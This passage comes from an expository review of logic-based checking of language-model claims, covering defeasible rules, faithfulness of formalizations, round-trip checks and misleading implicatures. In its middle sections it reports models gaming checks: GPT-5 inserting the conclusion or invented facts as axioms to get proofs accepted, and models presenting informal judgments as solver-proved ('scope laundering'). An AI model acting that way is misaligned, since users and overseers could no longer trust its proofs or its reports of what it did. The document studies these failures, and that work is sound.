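
This is correct, but the solver can now prove that the museum is closed on Monday 7 December only if it also has the premise that the date is not a public holiday. Without that premise, the claim is undetermined. Each new exception, such as a strike or a private event, requires another premise like this for every Monday of the year.

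A defeasible rule avoids the extra work by applying unless an exception is known. In a logic program, the rule could be:

> closed(D) :- monday(D), not holiday(D).

The sign ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the program can't prove what follows. No holiday is on record for 7 December, so the program concludes that the museum is closed. If somebody records 29 March as a holiday, the program withdraws its conclusion about that day. In classical logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion.

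This flexibility weakens the guarantee. Unlike a valid argument, a defeasible one can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If nobody records Easter Monday as a holiday, the program applies a sensible rule to a true fact and wrongly concludes that the museum is closed. In effect, the rule relies on the closed-world assumption about holidays.

Exceptions also explain some apparent contradictions. Farrugia and Dingli illustrate a conflict between reputable sources with two invented entries about metformin, a diabetes drug. One entry permits taking it with a common type of blood-pressure drug. The other advises against the combination if a measure of kidney function is below 45. Their trust scores, 0.914 and 0.890, are too close to decide between them, so the verdict for patients with stage 3 kidney disease is "Indeterminate". But stage 3 covers values from 30 to 59, and the entries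 need not conflict for patients at 45 or above. A rule that permits the combination unless the value is below 45 would be consistent with both entries and more useful to a doctor than "Indeterminate".

In *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, an AAAI symposium paper, Galitsky (2026) builds a checker around defeasible rules, which exceptions can override. A language model translates background knowledge and the answer under review into a logic program, in which each fact and rule has a label for details such as its time, source and probability. For example, a rule may predict a complication for any patient with an infection and a weakened immune system, with preventive treatment as a possible exception. Rules drawn from the main point of a sentence receive more weight than those from background remarks.

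Four methods of reasoning then estimate the probability that the rules defeat the claim, and the system flags the claim as a hallucination if the average of their estimates exceeds 0.9. This high threshold keeps the system from raising alarms too readily, but it also leaves a claim with an 85% chance of defeat unflagged. Galitsky describes the threshold as cautious and suited to medicine and law, but a lower one would be more cautious for a checker meant to protect patients.

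The table compares the full system with a plain logic program, using F1 scores for detecting hallucinations.

| Test set | Plain logic program | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Medical questions | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Everyday inferences | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Patients' own descriptions of symptoms | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The first three gains are large but uncertain, because each of those test sets contains only about 20 hallucinations (2% of 1,000 items), and a few lucky detections would change the score a lot. Galitsky made the hallucinations by attaching random, incompatible details to correct answers, and such errors are probably easier to catch than those a model makes itself. On the patients' descriptions, which are vague and leave much unsaid, the full system did worse than the plain program. This is discouraging because defeasible rules are meant to handle unstated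 information.

Twelve specialists also judged answers before and after seeing the system's report. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83%, compared with 73% with the plain program's report. Some of the gain may come from judging each answer a second time, but this wouldn't explain the difference between the two reports.

### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Lawyers write contracts to be explicit, so contracts should be a favourable case for strict logic. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ContractNLI, a public dataset of clauses from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a clause with a statement, and the original label records whether, on an ordinary legal reading, the clause entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by the solver's standard, logical entailment.

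The new standard changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". Only 20 labels changed in any other way. The paper gives the sample size as 400, but its totals for the new labels add up to 500. If those totals are right, about a third of the statements originally labeled "entailed" lost that label.

One clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to be checked is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't establish. A lawyer would probably accept the statement anyway.

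Other labels are harder to accept. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the statement to be judged is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues label the statement neutral because the clause doesn't mention speech. Many readers would reply that speech is a way of disclosing information. The annotators had similar doubts. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements, which a logician settled, were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

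Wang and colleagues then added modified statements that either supplied a missing assumption or removed the need for it, which brought the dataset to 610 items. They tested five models in several ways. With the plain prompt, the model received the annotators' guidelines and chose a label. In the other versions, it translated the clause and the statement into formulas, and either the model or the solver Z3 worked out the label. The last two columns show how two kinds of error changed from the plain prompt to Z3, as a share of all items.

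| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, model judges formulas | Accuracy, solver judges formulas | Neutral called entailed | Entailed called neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% → 3.9% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% → 1.1% | 9.8% → 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% → 8.2% | 6.5% → 18.1% |
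| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% → 11.3% | 4.2% → 27.3% |

When a fact-checker labels a neutral statement as entailed, it makes a false approval. Using the solver reduced false approvals for every model. Claude's reported rate with the solver, 3.9%, may be too low, because its listed errors add up to 12.0% while its accuracy implies a total error rate of 25.5%. Even if the missing 13.5 percentage points were all false approvals, the rate would be 17.4%, still below the 20.3% with the plain prompt.

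This also led to more rejected entailments, and the solver was more accurate overall than a plain prompt only for Claude. Some of the other models' losses have nothing to do with assumptions, because a model gains little from Z3 if it can't reliably write code for it. After three attempts at repair, between 6% and 29% of these models' programs still didn't run or contained contradictory premises, which count as errors, while Claude had no such failures.

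The labels also favour the solver, because they define entailment by the same test that the solver runs. Under the original labels, many of the 71 reclassified statements would count as correct approvals for the plain prompt and as wrong rejections for the solver. Which labels are better depends on the user. A lawyer looking for gaps in a contract needs the strict labels, while someone who wants to know how a court would read the clause may prefer the original ones.

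Even on labels that favour the solver, all five models were more accurate when they judged the formulas themselves, Claude by 8.5 points. By contrast, Olausson and colleagues found in 2023 that writing formulas didn't help a model that had to judge them without a solver. Claude reached 83.0% this way, but without proving its answers. The prompt told the models to get the label by running the solver, but they often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when an actual run of the same formulas gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rates ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the programs that never ran. The models were judging informally and presenting the result as formal. They were often right, but a user couldn't tell which answers had been proved.

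The opposite error was rare. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model had missed in the formulas.

### Premises that the checker supplies itself

If strict logic rejects too much because assumptions are missing, one option is to have the language model add them. Wang and colleagues asked their models to write legal background assumptions into the formulas. For a clause that obliges either party to return materials on request, one model added permissions and a rule about obligations that survive the end of the agreement, neither of which is in the clause. A solver would treat these additions as part of the contract and could use them to prove something the parties never agreed to.

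VeriCoT goes further and requests new premises whenever a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues had a language model rate the premises that it produced:

| Share of premises | Tax law | Biomedicine | Artificial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source text, and supported by it | 93.5% | 87.3% | 96.4% |
| From common sense, and acceptable | 83.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| From common sense, and necessary for the step | 77.0% | 81.1% | 77.4% |

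Feng and colleagues consider these results evidence of high quality, but they are less reassuring for a proof, where a single bad premise can be enough to prove a false step. Unnecessary premises do little harm, but about one in six of the common-sense premises in tax law was unacceptable. The ratings are also uncertain because another language model judged the premises, and it may make the same errors as the model that wrote them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that its premises are correct.

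A tax law example in the VeriCoT paper shows how this can go wrong. The question is whether section 3306(c)(1) of the US tax code applies to Alice, who paid Bob $3,200 for farm work. The only legal information given is that the section applies to agricultural labour. The model's reasoning at first noted that Alice is an American employer, so there might be a question of jurisdiction, which the available text didn't settle. VeriCoT couldn't translate "might" into a formula, so it rejected the chain of reasoning. The model then removed the doubt, and the shorter chain passed.

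The chain that passed relies on the premise that the section covers anyone who does agricultural labour. VeriCoT labels this common sense, but it is a legal rule, and almost the conclusion. It is also too broad, because the real section makes an exception for employers who pay farm workers $20,000 or more in a quarter. Alice paid far less, so the exception doesn't change the answer in her case. But for a large farm, the same premise would produce a valid proof of a wrong answer.

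Wang and colleagues suggest leaving such decisions to a lawyer. When the solver returns "neutral", software could search for the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result and show them to the lawyer, who would accept or reject them. They haven't tested the idea. In Alice's case, the lawyer would see one short rule about farm work and could check it against the statute before anyone relied on the proof.

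## Whether the formulas say what the text says

Even with true and complete premises, a solver can prove a false claim if the formulas don't mean the same as the sentences.

### What faithfulness means

A formalization is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original sentence. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines this more precisely. A formula represents a sentence if it holds exactly when the sentence is true, given the intended meaning of each symbol and any background assumptions.

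The definition has to mention the symbols because a formula alone doesn't settle what they mean. The survey's example is "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B", which becomes:

> Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)

If someone renamed the symbols to get P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁, c₂), a solver would treat the two formulas the same way. Neither version determines whether the first symbol means "is a cube" or "is a room". The names are only hints for human readers, so anyone judging faithfulness also needs a glossary, such as the English descriptions of Amazon's variables.

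A sentence can also have several faithful formulas. A formula for "Every student passed some exam" can use a relation between students and exams, or a single property, PassedSomeExam(x). Both are correct, but the second can't express which exam a student passed, so the solver can't connect it to another sentence in the source about the chemistry exam.

No proof can establish that a formula is faithful to the text, because the text is in ordinary language. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. Someone could translate the sentence into a second formula and have the solver compare the two, but the second translation might also be wrong. Every test of faithfulness ultimately depends on a person or a model interpreting the sentence.

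### How a mistranslation lets a false claim pass

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) classify the ways a translation can go wrong in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, where they call the formal premises "axioms". The table illustrates the main errors with the museum argument, in which the correct formula for "The museum is closed on Mondays" is ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d)).

| Error | Formula | Meaning |
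|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀d (Monday(d) ∧ Closed(d)) | Every day is a Monday, and the museum is always closed. |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃d (Monday(d) ∧ Closed(d)) | The museum is closed on at least one Monday. |
| Wrong direction | ∀d (Closed(d) → Monday(d)) | The museum closes only on Mondays. |
| Wrong scope | (∀d Monday(d)) → (∀d Closed(d)) | If every day is a Monday, the museum is always closed. |
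| Invented axiom | ∀d (Sunday(d) → FreeEntry(d)) | Admission is free on Sundays, which the source doesn't mention. |
| Omitted premise | Monday(7 December) is missing | Nothing identifies 7 December as a Monday. |
| Conclusion as axiom | Closed(8 December), when this is the claim | The claim is one of its own premises. |

Invented axioms include the unstated assumptions that Wang and colleagues found in models' translations of contracts. Kim and colleagues also list smaller errors, such as swapping two names or omitting a "not".

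Some translation errors are more dangerous than others. If a premise is stronger than the source, the solver can prove claims that the source does not support. Weakening or omitting a premise is fairly safe because it can make the checker reject some correct claims, although an omission can also hide a contradiction. The reverse is true of the claim being checked, because a formula that is too weak is easier to prove than the real claim. If a model translates only the first half of "A and B", the claim can pass even though B is false.

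Reversing the direction of a premise is enough to get a false claim approved. Suppose the museum is closed for the whole week of 7 December for roof repairs, and a checker receives these formulas:

- ∀d (Closed(d) → Monday(d))
- ¬Monday(8 December)
- claim: ¬Closed(8 December)

If the museum were closed on 8 December, the first formula would imply that the day was a Monday, which contradicts the second. The checker therefore approves the claim that the museum is open that day. Both source sentences are true, and the proof is valid. If the implication in the first formula had been written in the correct direction, the claim would have been undetermined.

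In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found this error in MALLS, a dataset of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. One sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes both.

A wrong connective in the claim can do as much damage. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, quote an example from FOLIO, a widely used set of logic problems that experts wrote. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO has:

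> ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

The arrow in the formula should be ∧ ("and"). An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so anything that isn't a musician makes the formula true. If the claim that some musicians live on the moon were written the same way, it would follow from the premise that the Eiffel Tower is not a musician.

### When models write both the formulas and the proof

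Kim and colleagues tested for formalization gaming, in which a model mistranslates in ways that help its own proof. A model that controls both the translation and the proof could get a proof accepted by changing the premises. Their definition covers any translation error that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model "intended" it.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from a similar set, Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion, and the model had to prove the conclusion, disprove it or report that it could do neither. The models wrote their formulas and proofs for the proof checker Lean, with up to three attempts if Lean returned an error. The researchers ran every setup three times.

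In the first group of setups, the model wrote everything in one pass. It either chose its own answer or was told to prove a particular one, with the option of reporting failure. To tempt the model to cheat, some instructions also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, and the models showed no sign of systematic gaming. When the models were free to choose which answer to prove and gave a definite one, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. When they had to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Many of these failures are expected, since a faithful translation allows a proof in at most one direction.

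Some apparent cheating came from errors in the benchmark. On FOLIO, each model proved both a conclusion and its negation for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the instructions. But several FOLIO problems have contradictory premises, including one in which James both works in the lab and doesn't. Lean will accept a proof of anything from such premises. The number fell to between 0 and 4 without the eight faulty problems that Kim and colleagues identified.

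Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the formulas behind 124 wrong answers. It found unfaithful formulas in 17 of the 49 cases with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it. The samples are small, but they suggest that pressure to find a proof makes mistranslation more likely.

In the last setup, Kim and colleagues separated the two tasks. One call to the model wrote the axioms and the statement to be proved. A second call received these and the original text, and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. This made the results worse, even though it looks like a sensible safeguard. On FOLIO, only about 70% of GPT-5's definite answers were right, down from 94%, although Lean had accepted the proofs.

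The main reason appears to be that GPT-5 ignored the instruction. It added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues left out two of these because the problems were faulty and had the judge classify the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge that the premises don't mention | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| Something that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
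| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to find a proof. On problems where it added axioms in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with added axioms and 1.31 in the runs without.

The setup made such behaviour likely. The second call couldn't correct a formula from the first step, and its instructions required a complete proof even when none existed. Its only example was a successful proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have caused some of the unfaithfulness. GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as an axiom and still answered "uncertain", so not every addition led to a false approval.

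Added axioms are at least easy to detect, because ordinary software can compare the formulas before and after the proof. A solver such as Z3 can't add axioms during the proof, since it works only from the formulas it receives.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. Its errors were in the translation itself, where this comparison doesn't help. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule connecting a place with the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the observation that this reading would make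 the theorem trivial.

DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer, "true", and most readers would interpret the premise the same way. But the model had already made the only real inference while translating, so the proof contributed nothing, and the judge missed this too.

The detection method can miss such cases because it checks only for wrong answers, proofs in both directions and changes between the two steps. A mistranslation that leads to the right answer produces none of these signals, so Kim and colleagues could find such errors only by having the judge examine a sample of correct answers. The judge is also unreliable. When the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they found that it had missed errors in six and had flagged some formulas that were merely worded differently. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max *adores*, and the judge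 accepted it. The finding that models rarely cheat in a single pass therefore doesn't show how many of their correct answers rest on unfaithful formulas.

### Translating there and back

Round-trip checking tests a translation without needing a correct formula for comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to Texas law in four steps:

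1. A language model translates a legal rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary.
2. In a separate call, without the original rule, the model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another separate call, it translates this English version into a second formula.
4. Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

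If a rule fails, a model decides which of the three translations first lost the meaning and repairs it, for up to three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested 150 traffic rules and 77 rules on hunting and fishing. To find out whether passing was meaningful, they also used a small textual-entailment classifier to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if the classifier labeled the two versions contradictory or unrelated.

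| Rules and model | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that failed the check as among those that passed, so the check gives some information about meaning. But because far more rules passed than failed, the four rows together contain 57 drifting rules that passed and 23 that failed. A company that reviewed only the failures would have missed more than two thirds of the drifting rules.

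Repair doesn't seem to have made drift much worse. Drift among the passing rules was about 15% both before and after repair, although the number of passing rules rose by almost half. Drift could have increased because repair is meant only to make the two formulas agree, and they can agree while both are wrong.

Two matching formulas can share an error because the second one comes from the first. Suppose the museum closes on the last Monday of each month:

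- *First formula:* ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d))
- *Back-translation:* "The museum is closed on Mondays."
- *Second formula:* ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d))

The first translation lost "the last … of each month", and no later step could restore it. The formulas match, so the rule passes, and a solver will prove that the museum is closed on 7 December, although it is open that day.

If the second and third translations were always perfect, every formula would pass, however badly it represented the rule. The check can expose an error in the first formula only when a later translation fails to reproduce it. This happens with strange formulas. A model asked to put the faulty FOLIO formula about musicians into English might well write "Some musicians love music", and the next translation would probably use ∧, which wouldn't match the original formula. A plausible mistake, like the one about Mondays,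 is more likely to pass. Better models may therefore make the check less informative, because they accidentally correct fewer errors.

Redundant translation, Amazon's method of comparing several models' versions, avoids this particular weakness because every model reads the original text.

Failing the check doesn't prove much either, since the fault may lie in the back-translation or the second formula. An author with training in formal methods judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors, so most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

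The rules that no attempt could repair contained nested conditions, exceptions, or numerical limits that depend on something else, all of which are common in law and company policies. For example, the back-translation tended to turn an exception such as "this duty does not apply if …" into a positive statement, so the next formula had the opposite meaning. Other rules failed because the fixed vocabulary lacked a word they needed.

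### Human reviewers

A person can compare a formula directly with the original sentence, which no solver can do. But people had worked on both of the datasets that researchers use most in this field, and both still contain many errors.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% and 42% of them, respectively. FOLIO's rate overstates the share of wrong sentences because 73 of the entries are whole stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the story wrong. If each faulty story contains only one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. These errors remained even though experts wrote FOLIO's formulas and a theorem prover had checked that they gave the expected answers. Such a check can't catch mistakes that leave the answer unchanged.

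The MALLS entries came from a part of the dataset that people had already reviewed. In their benchmark study, Brunello and colleagues concluded that many of the errors probably came from the reviewers' guidelines, which allowed either "all" or "some" where a sentence didn't specify. The guidelines accepted ∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)) for "A turtle has a shell and can swim", although the formula means only that *some* turtle has a shell and can swim. They also described → and ∧ as sometimes interchangeable, so reviewers who followed them could approve wrong formulas.

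Trained reviewers also disagree. The two in the audit by Brunello and colleagues initially gave different verdicts on the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries. They then discussed each case until they agreed. Part of the difficulty is that many sentences have more than one defensible reading. The reviewers marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries as ambiguous, often for reasons that also come up in fact-checking:

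- "Either A or B" may or may not allow both.
- "Some pets" may mean at least one pet or at least two.
- "An organization is non-profit if it meets these conditions" may give one way of qualifying or define the term completely.

The last ambiguity is the same one as in the parental-leave policy.

Checking every formula by hand is slow, so the audit also tested whether a model could help reviewers decide which formulas to check first. Google's Gemma 4 31B read each sentence and its formula, marked the formula as right, wrong or doubtful, and proposed corrections. In a simulation, a reviewer who started with the formulas marked doubtful or wrong had to check 20% of the FOLIO entries to make 90% of the dataset correct, compared with 76% without the model. For MALLS, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

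The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, which is optimistic given how often the real reviewers disagreed. But Gemma marked about half of the formulas in each dataset as right, and over 97% of those were right. A company with a long policy document could reasonably use such a model to decide which rules to review first. For a medical or legal policy, errors in up to 3% of the rules marked as right may still be too many.

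### Silent corrections

Most tests of translation use true sentences, but a fact-checker also has to translate false ones without correcting them. If a chatbot wrongly writes that the museum is open on Mondays, and the translating model predicts the opposite and writes "closed on Mondays", the false claim will pass the solver's check.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction and measure it in mathematics, where provers can often decide whether a formula is true. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a model alter each one so that it no longer followed. Each system under test translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the translations are faithful, the prover should be able to prove the original step but not the altered one.

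In one example, a step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changes the number 45 to 51. Kimina, a system trained to translate into Lean, correctly treated x as a real number in the original but made it a whole number in the altered version. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, including the wrong conclusion.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialized systems and four general-purpose models. A system's overall score is the share of its translations with a detectable failure. These include true steps that become false, false steps that become provable, and outputs that Lean can't read. The results were:

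- Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest failure rates and did better than every specialized system on all four sets of problems.
- All four general-purpose models, which also included GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus, made fewer silent corrections than the specialized systems.
- Goedel was the best of the specialized systems overall, followed by StepFun, Kimina and Herald. But it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems.

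Goedel's result probably reflects its training. Developers train such systems to produce statements that a prover can prove, which rewards turning a false statement into a true one. When Cornish and colleagues altered the steps with simple fixed rules instead of a model, Goedel's share of provable translations rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. Scoring well on correct sentences is therefore not enough reason to use a translator in a fact-checking pipeline.

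The model judges estimated that only about 2% of alterations accidentally left a step true, and human annotators agreed with one of the judges on 95.9% of a sample. A bigger limitation is that the score counts only errors that change whether a statement is true. A system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score, so the failure rates are minimums. It is also uncertain how well they carry over to claims about museums or medicines, whose vocabulary is much less standardized than that of mathematics.

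### How good translation has become

Published scores for translation into first-order logic have risen a lot, but part of the rise comes from better tests. In 2024, GPT-4 scored about 52% without examples in the paper that introduced FOLIO and about 80% in the one that introduced MALLS, but the two papers used different measures. FOLIO's test counted a whole problem as wrong if its formulas gave the wrong answer, even if only one sentence was mistranslated. The MALLS measure ignored the difference between "all" and "some", so a formula with the wrong one could get full marks.

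*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* used a stricter and clearer test. Each model received one sentence and a glossary of symbols, and Z3 checked whether its formula was equivalent to the reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, correctly translated 94% of 159 textbook sentences and 80% of 1,565 FOLIO sentences. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, scored 84% and 73%.

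Errors in FOLIO account for part of the gap between the two sets. For "Some musicians love music", o3-mini wrote the correct formula, with ∧, but was marked wrong because the reference formula was incorrect. Of 302 sentences on which both OpenAI models failed every time, 93 had faulty reference formulas.

The corrected datasets show how large this effect can be. The audit scored three models against the old references and then against the corrected ones, with the glossaries corrected as well:

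| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The FOLIO scores are lower than those for single sentences because each FOLIO entry is a whole story. Counting only unambiguous entries, Gemma reached 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS. All these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably translate better.

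Even when scores per sentence are high, a longer check can contain errors. An argument with five premises and a claim needs six faithful formulas. If each has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right may be as low as 64%, because the six 6% chances of error can add up to 36%. Many of the mistakes would block a proof instead of producing a false one, but a user can't tell from an approval which kind has occurred.

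Brunello and colleagues conclude in their survey that the strongest reasoning models now translate well when they receive the vocabulary in advance. This suits Amazon's checker better than VeriCoT, or any other checker for claims on arbitrary subjects, which has to create new terms as it goes. In the medal problem, the models went wrong in choosing terms, when they had to decide between a symbol for a place and one for an event. According to the survey, no study has yet directly measured how well models choose their vocabulary, and almost no systems reliably translate whole collections of documents.

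## Claims that are true but misleading

Even a correctly proved claim can mislead readers who infer more than its literal meaning. If the museum is closed for the whole week of 7 December but its website mentions only the closure on Monday the 7th, some readers will assume it is open on Tuesday and go then.

### What speakers imply without saying it

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in 1975. He argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful. They expect a speaker to give as much information as the situation calls for (Grice's maxim of Quantity) and to have evidence for what they say (part of his maxim of Quality). If the museum were also closed on Tuesday, a helpful employee would have written that, so readers conclude that it is open.

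Grice called a conclusion of this kind an implicature. One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction, as in "The museum is closed on Monday, and in fact all week." Solvers deal only with logical consequences, which can't be withdrawn this way. For example, "The museum is closed every day this week, but open on Tuesday" contradicts itself.

### The argument against logical fact-checking

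Chan and colleagues base their case on this gap. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fact-checking should catch misleading claims as well as false ones. A misleading claim is factually correct but has an implied meaning that is false or unsupported.
2. The implied meaning includes whatever readers would typically infer.
3. Readers typically infer things that do not logically follow.
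4. A logic-based checker approves any claim that follows from its verified premises.
5. So a logic-based checker will approve some misleading claims.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the third premise with the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with ..." Most readers will assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John decided before the fight, the sentence is literally true but gives the wrong impression.

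Although Kekatos and colleagues favour formal methods, they also support the first premise. They agree that finding technically true but misleading claims is part of a professional fact-checker's job.

The weak point in the definition is the phrase "or unsupported", because whether an inference has support depends on what the database contains. If the database records only that the museum closes on Mondays, then "the museum is closed on Mondays" counts as misleading even in an ordinary week, because readers infer that it opens on Tuesdays and nothing in the database confirms this. A definition limited to *false* implied meanings would avoid that result. The argument would still hold, but for fewer claims.

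### Five claims from one tariff

Chan and colleagues show how a checker goes wrong by imagining a database with a single verified premise, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%." The table lists the five claims they derive from it, slightly reworded. A stands for the premise and ◇ means "it is possible that".

| Rule | Claim that passes | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| From A, derive A ∨ B | Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will rise 10%. | Tariffs for some other European countries may rise 10%. |
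| From A, derive A ∧ A | Tariffs for France will rise 10%, and tariffs for France will rise 10%. | There will be two increases, one after the other. |
| From A, derive B → A | If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will rise 10%. | If interest rates fall, tariffs for France will not rise 10%. |
| From A, derive ¬A → B | If tariffs for France do not rise 10%, French goods will flood our market. | If tariffs for France rise 10%, French goods will not flood our market. |
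| From A, derive ◇A | Tariffs for France may rise 10%. | Tariffs for France may not rise 10%. |

Chan and colleagues are concerned that a checker will approve a true but misleading claim made by someone else, not that it will produce such a claim itself.

**The added "or".** "A or B" is true whenever A is, so the first claim passes. Experiments suggest that people resist this step. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes one in which participants learned that Ana had read *Don Quixote* and rejected the conclusion that she had read "*Don Quixote* or a newspaper, or both". They tended to accept "*Don Quixote* or a novel, or both" because they knew *Don Quixote* is a novel. Johnson-Laird and Ragni explain that people understand "A or B" as a list of possibilities, and the fact about Ana gave them no reason to put a newspaper on the list.

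The tariff claim also misleads in a way that Chan and colleagues don't mention. Readers will infer that France might be spared, because a speaker who knew that France was affected would simply say so. The premise rules that out but leaves the inference about other countries open.

The example with the repeated "and" is unnatural English, and it may not show a fault in logic. If the sentence means that there were two increases, the formula A ∧ A leaves one out. A formula that represented both increases would not follow from a premise about only one.

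The sentence about John and Marilyn is a better example. In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", so a solver that receives only the two facts can't distinguish a fight before the decision from one after it. Readers use more than word order to infer the order of events. According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni, people who read that a woman died and took the medicine are likely to accept that she took the medicine first.

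**The two "if" statements.** Solvers usually receive "if X, then Y" as the material conditional, which is false only when X is true and Y is false. The claim about interest rates therefore passes because its Y is true, and the claim about French goods passes because its X is false.

In everyday language, "if" works differently. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that people judge a conditional by the cases where its "if" part is true, and often treat the other cases as irrelevant. By that standard, the two tariff claims have different faults.

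The premise doesn't cover what would happen if tariffs for France did not go up. The claim about French goods is therefore an unsupported prediction, and it passes only because the formula is weaker than the sentence. This is a translation error, like the misplaced arrow in FOLIO's formula about musicians. Amazon's checker would avoid this mistake because it first tests whether its rules exclude the "if" part. Here they do, so it would return "Impossible".

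The claim about interest rates still holds under a better translation into logic. If tariffs will go up whatever happens, they will go up if interest rates don't fall, and Amazon's checker would return "Valid". But the claim misleads readers by falsely implying that interest rates affect whether tariffs go up.

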